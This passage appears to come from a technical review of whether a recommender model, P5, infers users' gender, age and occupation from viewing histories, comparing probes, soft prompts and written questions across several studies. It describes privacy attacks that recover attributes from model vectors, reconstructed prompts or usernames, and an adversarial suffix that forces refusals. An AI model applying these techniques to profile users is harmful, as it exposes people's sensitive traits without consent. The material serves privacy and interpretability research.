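OpenLlama recommended films about as well as the T5-based model, so weaker recommendation performance doesn't appear to explain the difference. With viewing histories in the prompt, OpenLlama ranked the correct film first among 101 candidates 33.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the T5-based model. The correct film was in the top ten 68.2% of the time for OpenLlama and 67.4% for T5.

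Part of the drop may come from which of the model's vectors the classifier was given. OpenLlama has no encoder and processes text from left to right, so the vector for a token reflects only that token and those before it. The prompt for sequential recommendation names the user both before and after the list of films, and only the vectors at the second mention can reflect the list. In T5's encoder, the vectors at both mentions can reflect the whole prompt. Hua and colleagues do not specify which of OpenLlama's vectors they used, so the lower scores do not show that larger models learn less about their users.

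### Later studies

No later study appears to have repeated all three methods on one recommender. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026) came closest in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, but they used only a classifier. They trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M and the Insurance data, starting from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. Their classifier had two layers instead of seven and read one vector that summarised the whole prompt.

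Cui and colleagues report the average distance between each class's AUC and 50%. For MovieLens prompts with viewing histories, the distance was 21.9 points for gender, 19.1 for age and 12.4 for occupation. The gender figure corresponds to an AUC of about 72%, close to the results from Hua and colleagues. The occupation figure looks much higher than theirs, but it counts distances both above and below 50%, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. An uninformative classifier tested on 604 users would average about 6 points across the 21 occupations.

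On Insurance, the distances from chance were 11.2 points for marital status, 3.4 for occupation, 1.9 for age and 0.9 for gender. Hua and colleagues found the same order with their classifier. This agreement makes the overall pattern more credible, because the two studies used different language models, classifiers and vectors. But the signal for marital status was much weaker, at less than half the distance from chance that Hua and colleagues found. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Cui and colleagues divided marital status into eight classes and, since the data lack reliable dates, used Insurance prompts without purchase histories.

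This is only partly a replication, because Cui and colleagues took their figures for P5 and its fairer version from the original paper instead of running those models again. They do not explain how they divided users between training and testing for the classifier. For the recommender, they trained on each user's earlier choices and tested on the last one. If they divided the classifier's data in the same way, the classifier was trained on every test user's label, and its scores could be too high.

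Research on chatbots has combined written questions with classifiers, but not with soft prompts. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) showed Kimi K2.6, a large language model, 8,011 real conversations from people who had reported their gender, age and other traits, and asked it to choose the user's group for each trait. Kimi answered for 7,481 and refused the rest, most of which were about controversial topics. It scored 58.6% for gender, above the 49.8% from always choosing the most common group, but its 50.5% for age was below the equivalent baseline of 52.8%.

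Neplenbroek and colleagues then trained linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In some later layers, the probes generally beat both random guessing and the majority baseline, but their scores were low. The written question was used on different models, so we can't tell from these results which method recovers more from the same model. The researchers kept all conversations from one participant in the same part of the data, a safeguard that matters for any repeat of the P5 experiment.

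*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) combined linear probes with direct questions about the user's age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The number of short user introductions used to train the probes ranged from 442 for socioeconomic status to 1,282 for age. The models could answer the questions freely, and some replies named several groups because the model could not determine which one applied. P5's constrained generation would not have allowed such a reply.

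## Three readings of an above-chance score

Researchers disagree about what it means when a classifier recovers an attribute that nobody gave the model, as happened with gender in P5. Some conclude that the model has inferred the attribute and could reveal it. Others conclude only that a classifier can predict the attribute from the model's vectors, perhaps because of what the classifier learned or what the prompt contained. Still others think the result matters little either way unless someone can get the attribute by asking the model, or the attribute changes the recommendations.

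### The model has inferred the attribute

Hua and colleagues conclude that P5 infers sensitive attributes and that its parameters hold this information for generating recommendations. This conclusion combines three claims, that P5 infers the attribute, stores it and uses it. Elsewhere they write only that P5 "possibly" uses it.

The main argument for this reading is that knowing the attribute helps to predict what a user will choose, so training finds it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a mathematical version for language models in general. Suppose a hidden trait *c*, such as gender, affects the next film *y*, and the prompt *x* matters only because of what it reveals about *c*. Then

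P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c) × P(c | x)

Suppose 30% of women and 10% of men would choose a particular film next. If a user's history makes it 80% likely that the user is a woman, the correct probability of choosing it is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%. For a user with no history, it is about 16%, because 28% of MovieLens users are women. The training loss is lowest when the model gives the correct probabilities, so a model with enough data and capacity should behave as if it had estimated each user's gender.

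The weak point is the assumption that history matters only through gender, which is clearly false for films. A model could reach 26% by tracking a taste for musicals, without representing gender. If women and men differ in that taste, a classifier could still predict gender from it. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a stronger result, that a model's vectors encode the log-probabilities of hidden traits linearly. But one of its conditions implies that the trait is certain given the text, which is far from true of gender given a list of film numbers.

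#### Overlearning

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) argue that models also learn attributes that do not help with their task. They call this overlearning. In one experiment they trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces. A second classifier, given only the vectors from the network's last layer, identified the person's race 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always naming the most common group. Race and gender were almost unrelated in these photographs. The result barely changed when they trained the network on faces of a single race, where recognising race could not have helped.

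Their conjectured explanation is that complex data lead a network to develop general-purpose features. In support, they found that a network trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting state than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people.

An above-chance score may only show that the network preserved information already visible in its input, such as a person's race in a photograph. Song and Shmatikov compared their attack mainly with guessing, which does not rule this out. In another experiment, which partly addresses this possibility, they retrained a trained network to predict the sensitive attribute from a small labelled set. With a set 2% of the size of the original training data, the retrained network identified who wrote a tweet 13 percentage points more accurately than a network trained from scratch, so the original training had produced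 something useful for the new task. The advantage was smaller on most other datasets, and on medical records the retrained network was often slightly worse.

P5's encoding of gender isn't overlearning in the strict sense, because gender and film choice are related. The idea matters more for attributes that would not improve the recommendations. Overlearning does not always occur, though. On the Insurance data, the classifier could not predict gender from P5's vectors.

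#### The user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) use "user model" to mean a chatbot's internal representation of the person it is talking to. They trained linear probes to read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the vectors of LLaMa2Chat-13B. The probes generally became more accurate in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes were not just picking up information from the text of the conversation.

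In a study with 19 participants, they also noticed several cases where the probe was wrong about a user but consistent with how the chatbot treated that user. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the probe classed him as a woman. Such shared mistakes would be surprising if the probe had no connection to what drives the chatbot's answers. But the same misleading words in the conversation could have caused both errors, and a handful of anecdotes cannot rule that out.

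More direct support comes from experiments that change the answers by altering the vectors. Chen and colleagues ran some of these. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) found an internal signal in five models that tracked changes in recommendations.

### The score shows only that a classifier can predict the attribute

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether a successful probe shows that a model's vectors encode grammar or only that the probe has learned grammar itself. They point out that if the vectors preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The seven-layer classifier might likewise recover from P5's vectors which films a user watched, and learn from thousands of labelled users which films women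 prefer. In that case, P5 would have contributed little more than a copy of the prompt. To detect when a probe has learned the task itself, Hewitt and Liang test probes on random labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, went further. They measure what vectors reveal by mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an attribute *A* and the vectors *R* that a model computes from a text *S*,

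I(A; R) = H(A) − H(A | R)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the vectors, and H(A | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing the vectors from the text can lose information about *A* but cannot add any, so I(A; R) is at most I(A; S). If different texts always produce different vectors, one can in principle recover the text from the vectors. The two quantities are then equal, meaning the vectors contain exactly as much information about the attribute as the text does.

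This result also applies to the argument from deeper layers. If accuracy rises with depth, the later layers have made information about the user easier for a linear probe to extract, without adding any that the conversation lacked. Making that information easier to extract may still be an important part of what the model does.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's accuracy shows that the vectors encode the answer or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because the two are the same in terms of mutual information. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, while Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that do badly on random labels.

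Mutual information is an awkward measure for P5, however. The uncertainty about a MovieLens user's gender is about 0.86 bits. A user number already carries all 0.86 bits, because each user has one recorded gender, which a complete table of users would reveal. An attacker without that table learns nothing about gender from the number. A pattern in the vectors would help if it held for users whose gender the attacker does not know, and P5 could have created such a pattern by giving similar vectors to users with similar tastes.

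*Conditional probing* (2021) argues that a representation is useful because it makes information more accessible, so estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Pimentel and colleagues also say that future work should focus on ease of extraction, but they note that nobody had a good definition of it.

The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the attribute. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that researchers can rarely tell which of two correlated features a probe has detected. A probe trained on gender labels might be detecting a taste for war films. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to guess users' genders, but it matters for the claim that P5 has inferred gender. The paper also notes that a probe's success is good evidence that information is present, but its failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

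In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) argues that the main problem is that the model and the probe are trained separately. The model first learns its own task, and the probe then learns to predict the attribute from the model's vectors. The score depends on the model, the probe and the data used for each. It does not show whether the model uses the attribute in its own predictions.

*How High Is 0.6?* argues that a raw probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well simple features of the input predict the same thing. It found that Chen and colleagues' chatbot probes did little or no better than word counts. Language models had written the conversations in that study while playing users with assigned attributes, so the text revealed the attributes. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that such scores neither establish nor rule out a user model.

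### Only answers and recommendations matter

A model's vectors affect users only if someone learns a fact about them from the vectors or if the vectors change the recommendations they receive. Hua and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own written prompts, which failed to recover users' attributes. They call this failure an advantage because it means P5 will not leak those attributes too easily.

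Neplenbroek and colleagues studied outputs directly by adding salary questions to the end of real conversations and comparing the recommended salaries across demographic groups. Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations after two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The conversation's topic predicted the models' advice better than the user's demographic group did. These figures are more informative than a probe score for someone who cares about outputs, although topic can be a partial proxy for demographic group.

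*Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences use the word "representation", notes that information in one brain area may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it. By that standard, a classifier that reads gender from P5's vectors does not by itself show that P5 represents gender.

The privacy advantage that Hua and colleagues describe lasts only until someone obtains the model's parameters or vectors and can use a trained method. Song and Shmatikov describe a realistic case in which a phone runs the first part of a model and, to keep the original data private, sends only the resulting vectors to a company's servers. An observer who can run the same part of the model on labelled examples can train a classifier on the resulting vectors and apply it to those of other users.

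*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on a language model's internal state. The attack estimated the ages of 300 authors from less than 0.2% of the state, without reading the text. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier work on recommenders in which shared user vectors leaked private attributes.

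Keeping the vectors secret may not be enough either. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) reconstructed the prompts that two language-model recommenders had received, and recovered 83% to 87% of the user profile information in them. P5's prompts contain no such profile, but they may contain a viewing history. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that tests guesses about a user against an agent's visible choices over repeated interactions. So a model's failure to reveal an attribute when asked directly is weak evidence of privacy, even for someone who cares only about outputs.

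### Where the readings are compatible

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of words such as "encode" and "leak". *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper about recognising the intentions of drones, separates three properties that apply equally well here:

- Vectors encode an attribute if they share any information with it.
- The attribute is decodable if a given type of probe can predict it with a given accuracy.
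- The model uses the attribute if changing the attribute, by intervention, changes the output.

The paper proves that encoded information can be too weak for any probe to decode with the required accuracy. It also proves that a model may not use information that a probe can decode. One reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, is that vectors can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

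Given these distinctions, all three readings could be partly right about P5. A classifier can decode gender from its vectors, though it may have learned much of the connection from labelled users, and written questions still recover nothing. Some researchers hold more than one of these positions. Hua and colleagues believe that P5 has inferred users' attributes and also welcome the failure of written prompts. Song and Shmatikov doubt that anyone can list everything a model has learned, so they want regulators to focus on how people apply models.

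### Four questions that divide them

The readings conflict when a researcher moves from "a classifier can predict gender from these vectors" to a claim about what P5 knows, stores or does. Evidence on four questions could support or undermine that inference.

1. Why do written questions fail? The model may have the answer but be unable to connect it with the question. It may also have no answer, in which case the trained methods succeeded by learning from labels that the written prompt lacked.
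2. What do the probe and the input contribute? The most informative of the missing controls is a classifier that receives only the list of films. If it did as well as the one that reads P5's vectors, an attacker who already had the list would not need P5, though an attacker who had only the vectors would still learn something.
3. What do the parameters hold about a user? The test is whether a classifier can recover gender when the prompt contains the user number but no viewing history.
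4. Does the model use the attribute it encodes? Testing this requires changing or removing the information inside the model and checking whether the recommendations change.

| Question | Expected if the model has inferred the attribute | Expected if the score comes from the probe or the input | What matters if only outputs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why written questions fail | A model that can connect the question with its information about users will answer correctly | Written questions will do better when the prompt supplies the evidence and enough labelled examples | Whether any question that an outsider could ask succeeds |
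| What the probe and the input contribute | A simple probe on the vectors will clearly beat a classifier that sees only the films | A classifier that sees only the films will do about as well | Whether an attacker could get the vectors but not the films |
| What the parameters hold | The user number alone will be enough for users seen in training | Scores will fall towards chance without the viewing history | Whether outsiders can get a copy of the parameters |
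| Whether the model uses the attribute | Changing the encoded attribute will change the recommendations | A high score may go with no change at all | The size of any change in the recommendations |

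## When a written question works and when it fails

Written questions did no better than chance on P5, but they have worked well on general-purpose language models since 2023. Comparing the two cases helps narrow down why they failed on P5.

### Inferring attributes from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Beyond Memorization*. They collected comments from 520 real Reddit users and asked nine language models to guess attributes such as age, sex, income and location. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess about 85% of the time and a correct answer among its top three guesses about 95% of the time.

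In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn". The comment never names a city, but the manoeuvre is a well-known feature of driving in Melbourne. A model can infer the city without any labelled users because its training text linked the phrase to Melbourne.

People read the profiles and labeled them, and Staab and colleagues scored the models only on labels the readers were fairly sure about. The 85% therefore measures how well a model finds clues that a person could also find, not how often ordinary writing contains such clues.

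*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts on newer models, this time with synthetic comments. GPT-4o was right 71.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.4%. On a second set, produced by language models playing invented people on social media, the two scored 70.6% and 67.5%. Smaller open models mostly scored between 40% and 57%. Accuracy also varied by attribute. Llama 2 13B was right about place of birth 84% of the time, gender 79%, age 36% and education 16%.

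A model with web access can infer a user's attributes from a username alone. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave such models only the usernames of X accounts. Their data included 1,384 people who had reported their own age, gender, socioeconomic status and politics in a survey. They describe the models' accuracy as moderate to high.

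They also tested a Mistral model, which answered the same questions but was usually wrong. When they asked it to explain its choices, it replied that it could not access or analyse individual accounts. Its answers had looked like those of the other models, although it had no information about the users. Like P5's "user_10", a username is useful only to a model that can connect it with something the person did.

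### Inferring gender from film titles

Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct contrast with P5 in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*. They also used MovieLens-1M, but they gave Llama 3 8B the titles of the films each user had watched and asked it to infer the user's gender, with no labelled users in the prompt. They repeated the question with several invented personas, such as people of different ages and professions, and took a majority vote.

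One persona's answers were 71.9% accurate, barely above the majority baseline of 71.7%, while the vote reached 76.4%. The persona's accuracy doesn't show whether the model detected any women.

Xin and colleagues also report F1 scores, from which we can work out how many men and women the model identified. Their F1 for random guessing is 59.5%, which fits a score calculated for men (a score for women would be about 36%). The share of all users who are men and whom the model called men is then

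F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

The majority vote has an F1 of 83.53% and an error rate of 23.56%, so the men it correctly identified make up 0.8353 × 0.2356 / (2 × 0.1647), or 59.7%, of all users. Men make up 71.7% of users, so the vote identified 83% of them. The remaining correct answers are for women. The AUC of a two-way answer is the average of the share of men and the share of women correctly identified.

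| Method | Accuracy | Men identified | Women identified | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | 71.7% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| One persona | 71.9% | 78% | 57% | 67% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 83% | 59% | 71% |

Asking Llama 3 8B an ordinary question about film titles worked nearly as well as the trained methods did on P5, where the soft prompt had an AUC of 70.84% and the classifier 74.71%. The comparison is rough because Llama 3 8B is far larger than P5 and may have been given many more films per user than the five in P5's published prompts.

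The model's explanation for one user listed *Indiana Jones*, *Crocodile Dundee* and *Blade* as films that appeal to men, while its explanation for another listed *Cinderella*, *My Fair Lady* and *Titanic* as signs of a woman. These stereotypes are accurate often enough to raise the score. A list such as "17, 1991, 29" gives a model no such cues.

### Numbers that P5 never linked to words

Hua and colleagues suggest that written prompts failed because P5 had not linked its user and film numbers to words such as "female". They did not test this explanation, but a strong argument supports it when the prompt contains no labelled users.

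If the recorded gender of every MovieLens user were swapped, P5's training data would stay the same, because it contains no genders, and so would the trained model. Even if P5 had sorted its users into two groups that matched gender perfectly, nothing in that data would link either group to the word "female". A direct question could therefore have succeeded only by luck, or if T5's original training text had included information about these users or film numbers.

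Solved examples remove this obstacle in principle because they link the words to particular users, so the argument applies to only two of the four written prompts that Hua and colleagues describe. It also doesn't apply to film titles, because a language model's training text already discusses *Titanic* and its audience.

The soft prompt made P5 answer with the same two words and scored well above chance, so information about gender can reach P5's output as a word. The written prompts lacked a way to connect that information to the two words, which the soft prompt learned from thousands of labelled users.

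A researcher could isolate the effect of the numbers by training two recommenders on the same histories, one with film numbers and the other with titles, and asking both the same questions. If only the recommender trained on titles answered above chance, the numbers would explain the other's failure. Replacing the titles with numbers in the prompt for Llama 3 8B would be easier but less informative. Llama would almost certainly fail, but unlike P5, it has never learned which film numbers go together.

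### Training on recommendation alone

P5 may also have failed because its training on recommendation never taught it to answer questions like these. The Llama model that succeeded with film titles had been trained to follow many kinds of instructions. T5 had learned other tasks before it became P5, but further training on a narrow task can weaken a model's earlier abilities.

A simple way to check whether a model can process the question is to put the answer in the prompt, as in "User_10 is male. What is the gender of user_10?" The model then only has to copy a word. If P5 answered "female" as often as "male" here, or gave the same answer regardless of the gender in the first sentence, we could not infer from its failure on the real question what information it holds about user 10.

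*Reading Between the Prompts* includes a check of this kind on chatbots. Simulated users gave their income group when they introduced themselves, talked about unrelated things for six rounds and then asked the model what their socioeconomic status was. Llama 3.1 8B named the right group 97.4% of the time. Hua and colleagues report no such check for P5.

If P5 failed the check, the next step would be to mix ordinary questions and answers into its recommendation training, without including anyone's gender. A model trained this way should be able to copy the answer from the prompt. If its score on the real question also rose, the narrow training would explain at least part of the original failure. If that score stayed at chance, the failure would need another explanation.

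A model trained to answer questions may still be unable to report what a classifier finds in its vectors. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models and found a large gap between what the models reported and what the classifiers found. The task had nothing to do with users, and the number of labels is the most likely reason for much of the gap.

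### A few labelled examples against thousands

A written prompt for P5 had room for about 40 labelled users, or 15 with film histories, compared with 5,436 for the soft prompt. Having so few examples matters most for a model that cannot use the meaning of film titles.

Fifteen users with five films each supply at most 75 film numbers, or about 2% of the films in MovieLens, so most of the films user 10 watched would probably not appear in the examples. To use the examples, P5 would have to find similarities between his films and those of the example users, then work out which similarities go with gender. Even a good learner would struggle to do this with 15 people, only about four of them women.

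#### The same vectors with and without labels

Xin and colleagues ran a useful comparison, although for another purpose. They trained a classifier to predict gender from the user vectors of a matrix factorisation model trained on MovieLens. After training on 80% of the users, it reached an AUC of 71.6% on the rest. They also divided the users into two clusters with each of three standard methods that use no labels. The AUCs of those clusters, calculated in the same way as for the film titles, are only about 49%, 54% and 56%.

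The vectors contained a good deal of information about gender in both cases. Without labels, the clustering methods mostly grouped users by other differences, perhaps how many films they had watched or how old those films were. Gender is not the most prominent of the many patterns in viewing histories. This supports the view that attribute recovery depends heavily on labels, even when the information is already in the vectors.

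#### *Structured but Silent*

Choo and colleagues asked whether models recognise what a user's request would require. They labelled each request on three points:

- whether it needs information from outside the model and the request itself
- whether it needs calculation, comparison or other processing
- whether it would change something, such as making a booking

The question "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information, needs no processing, and changes nothing. An answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

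Linear probes trained on 1,600 labelled requests and tested on 920 others were right 94.02% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. The same model's written answers were right 68.04% of the time when the prompt described the categories and included four solved examples. In 29.6% of cases only the probes were right, and in 3.6% only the written answer was. On the other three models, the gap between probes and written answers was 25 to 38 points.

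Choo and colleagues also trained three classifiers that never used the tested models' vectors. Two worked from word and letter patterns, and the third from a general-purpose numerical summary of the sentence. With the same 1,600 labels, they scored between 83% and 86%. A classifier can therefore beat the written answers by 15 points or more by learning how the researchers labelled requests, without access to anything inside the model. Higher classifier scores alone therefore don't show that the models had the answers but did not express them, as the paper's title suggests they did.

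The probes still beat the best of these classifiers by 8 points. Their lead grew to about 22 points on requests with deliberately misleading wording, where the probes scored 60.5% and the best text classifier 38.6%. So the vectors do contain useful information beyond the surface wording, but the 26-point gap can't all be attributed to knowledge missing from Llama's written answers.

The gap also varied between the three points, from 18.5 percentage points for outside information to 8.5 for processing and 1.2 for whether the request would change something. For the last, the prompt gave a fairly strict rule based on the verb, so "find a hotel" counts as only looking for information even if the user plans to book one. A clear rule may make up for a lack of examples, though this category may just have been easier.

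Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods had different access to the model, and that another prompt might have worked better.

#### Giving both methods the same labels

The obvious experiment for P5 is to train the classifier and the soft prompt on the same 15 or 40 users that the written prompt contained, then on 150, 500 and so on. Each test needs many random choices of users, because results from such small groups vary a lot. If the trained methods also scored close to 50% with 15 users, the shortage of labels would be enough to explain why the written prompts failed. If they scored well above 50%, something else must have limited the written prompts.

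At about 34 tokens per example, all 5,436 labelled users would take up about 185,000 tokens. That is far too long for P5 but fits into the input of many current models, so a researcher could include every label in a written prompt to a recommender built on one of them.

### Defaulting to the most common group

A model may have some evidence about a user and still give the same answer for nearly everyone, because the evidence is too weak to outweigh the difference in group sizes. MovieLens has about 2.5 men for every woman. If a model has picked up this ratio, perhaps from the solved examples in the prompt, it should answer "female" only when a user's films are at least 2.5 times as typical of women as of men, because otherwise "male" is more likely to be correct.

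This can hide a real signal. Suppose again that the evidence for women and for men follows bell curves of equal width, and that the model always gives the likelier answer.

| AUC of the underlying evidence | Women called "female" | Men called "female" | AUC of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.7% (as for the classifier on P5) | 30% | 7% | 61% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 50.3% |

In the second case, the model's evidence has an AUC of 60%, clearly better than chance, but its answers score 50.3%, almost exactly what Hua and colleagues found for written prompts about gender on MovieLens. The match may be a coincidence, since a model that always prefers the word "male" for no good reason would score about the same. Still, this case shows that P5's written answers cannot rule out a weak signal. They are harder to reconcile with a signal as strong as the classifier's, which should have produced written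 answers with an AUC of about 61%.

#### Kimi's guesses about real users

Neplenbroek and colleagues found this kind of defaulting in Kimi K2.6, a much more capable model. They used conversations from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and gave no solved examples in the prompt. The scores below, for all seven attributes, are micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every conversation gets exactly one answer.

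| Attribute | Options | Kimi K2.6 | Always the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 2 | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 3 | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 4 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 4 | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 3 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 4 | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 3 | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the majority baseline on only two of the seven attributes. It answered too often that the user was male, white, a native English speaker and between 18 and 34, and it never chose "55+". For education it often chose the middle level, but its score was so far below the baseline that the middle level was probably not the most common one in the data. A model's default answers can reflect assumptions about who uses chatbots, and those may be wrong for a particular group of users.

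These results are much weaker than those of Staab and colleagues, probably partly because of the labels. PRISM participants reported their own attributes, so Kimi had to predict a person's age even if nothing in the conversation indicated it. Kimi also received only one conversation at a time. Many were about topics such as abortion or racism at work, and may contain few clues to whether the writer is married.

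#### Probes on two other models

Neplenbroek and colleagues report macro-averaged F1 for their linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. This metric gives every group equal weight, so a method that ignores small groups scores lower. The highest scores were around 40 with all groups included, and around 70 with only two groups of equal size for each attribute, where random guessing would score 50. Some of these two-group tasks were also easier because they left out the people in between. For age on PRISM, the probes only had to distinguish users aged 18 to 24 from those over 55.

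The probes' scores can't be compared with Kimi's because the measures and the models both differ. Nobody tested whether Kimi's vectors contain the ages its answers missed, or asked Gemma the questions Kimi answered. Neplenbroek and colleagues left the smaller models out of the prompting test partly because they have trouble producing answers in the required format. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for a user's race, mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated their race. This suggests that one of the probed models also falls back on a default answer when asked directly.

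To test for defaulting, a researcher would save the probabilities P5 gives "female" and "male" for each user, instead of only its answer, and rank users by the ratio of "female" to "male". A general preference for "male" lowers this ratio for everyone but leaves the order unchanged, so it doesn't affect the AUC. An AUC of 60% would show that the probabilities contain a signal missing from the answers. If the AUC stayed at 50%, defaulting could not be the explanation. The test would take little extra work, because Hua and colleagues already had these probabilities, which constrained generation uses to choose each word.

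### Declining to answer

Chatbots can also fail because they refuse or avoid the question. *Reading Between the Prompts* studied this with 14,000 simulated conversations on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In some of them, the user began with a phrase such as "I'm a person with low income". In others, the user gave no personal details but talked about foods, drinks, hobbies or traits associated with a group. The researchers then looked for the user's group in four ways:

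- A linear probe predicted it from the model's vectors. They had trained the probe on short introductions that either named a group or gave no information.
- Surprisal is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to a word. The researchers added the words "I think the race of this user is" and checked which group had the lowest surprisal, meaning that the model found it the likeliest continuation.
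- A direct question asked, for example, "What is my race?"
- Indirect questions asked for something that could depend on the attribute, such as the best phone for the user or a story about a festival from the user's culture.

The results for income group show how much these measures can differ. In these conversations, the user stated their income group at the start and then discussed neutral topics for six rounds. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a method gave the right group.

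| Model | Probe | Lowest surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 21.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 92.2 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 0.3 |

Gemma never named the income group in its answers, although the user had stated it and the probe was almost always right. Gemma had answered correctly 61% of the time just after the introduction, so it could produce such an answer. Across the models and attributes, answers that named no group were most often statements that the model had no access to personal data unless someone had shared it. The scores for indirect questions are probably too low, because only explicit mentions of a group counted. For example, Llama sometimes recommended "budget-friendly" products to low-income users, which did not count.

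The surprisal results are especially relevant because they come from the model's own word probabilities. A probe could have learned a connection from its labels that the model can't use. Surprisal involves no such training, so Gemma must have been able to link the conversation to the right words, even though it gave a different kind of reply when the user asked.

#### When the user states nothing

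The gap was also large when the only clues about the user were stereotypes. In conversations about things associated with Asian users, the probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. "Asian" had the lowest surprisal in 98.4% of cases, compared with 0.8% in neutral conversations. Gemma never answered "Asian" when asked directly. Across all the stereotype-based conversations, no model named the associated group in more than 2.4% of its direct answers.

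Indirect questions sometimes revealed more. After conversations that included things associated with Hispanic people, Llama mentioned that group in 34.3% of its answers to indirect questions, but it never did so after a neutral conversation. When a user who had discussed things associated with Asian people asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

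These simulated users have no true race or gender, so the tests measure which group a model associates with a conversation, not whether it can identify a real person. The probe was also sometimes unreliable. It classed Gemma's user as a child in every neutral conversation, although the user had said nothing about age. Its high scores on conversations about children's interests therefore mean little, because neutral conversations scored just as high.

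#### The wording of the request

Whether a model declines depends on how someone asks. Staab and colleagues' prompts present the task as text analysis, and Yan and colleagues note that such prompts do not trigger refusals. The browsing models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested never refused to profile an account, although Kimi refused some of the PRISM conversations. A user who asks "What is my race?" and gets an evasive reply might reasonably conclude that the model has made no guess, but someone who pastes the same conversation into an analyst's prompt could get a guess.

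Yan and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of refusal. They left a person's comments unchanged and added a short string at the end, which a search program had chosen to make the model begin its reply with a phrase such as "I cannot". Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 1.7%, or to 14.1% if the attacker replaces each refusal with a random guess. The comments still contained all the clues, so almost the entire drop came from the model being less willing to answer.

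To separate refusal from ignorance, a researcher can restrict the output to the allowed answers or compare their surprisal.

### Which explanations remain for P5

Refusal cannot explain why written questions failed on P5, because generation was constrained. The other four explanations are still possible, and more than one may be right. When the prompt contained no labelled users, the lack of any link between numbers and words is enough to explain the failure.

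The failure of the prompts with solved examples is harder to explain. They did supply a link, but only for a handful of people, and P5 had not been trained to learn from examples in its input. Either limitation would make failure likely, and the published results can't separate their effects. Defaulting could also have hidden a weak signal.

Testing word probabilities and testing whether the model can repeat a stated gender are easiest, because they need only the original model. Training the classifier on 15 or 40 users would take little more effort. Comparing film numbers with titles requires a new recommender, so it makes sense to do that last.

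## What the probe and the input contribute to the score

The classifier and the soft prompt beat chance on P5 after training on the recorded gender of about 5,400 MovieLens users. Part of their success may come from what they learned from those labels, and part from the film numbers in each prompt. Researchers have developed several controls, mostly in studies of grammar, to separate these contributions from the model's own.

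### Random labels as a control

Suppose a researcher replaces each MovieLens user's recorded gender with a coin flip and trains a classifier to predict the result. P5 cannot have inferred the coin flips from anyone's viewing. But if the researcher splits the data into training and test sets by sentence instead of by user, a large enough network can memorise most users' labels. If only 2% of the test sentences are about users missing from the training data, the network guesses half of those correctly and gets the rest right, for an accuracy of 99%.

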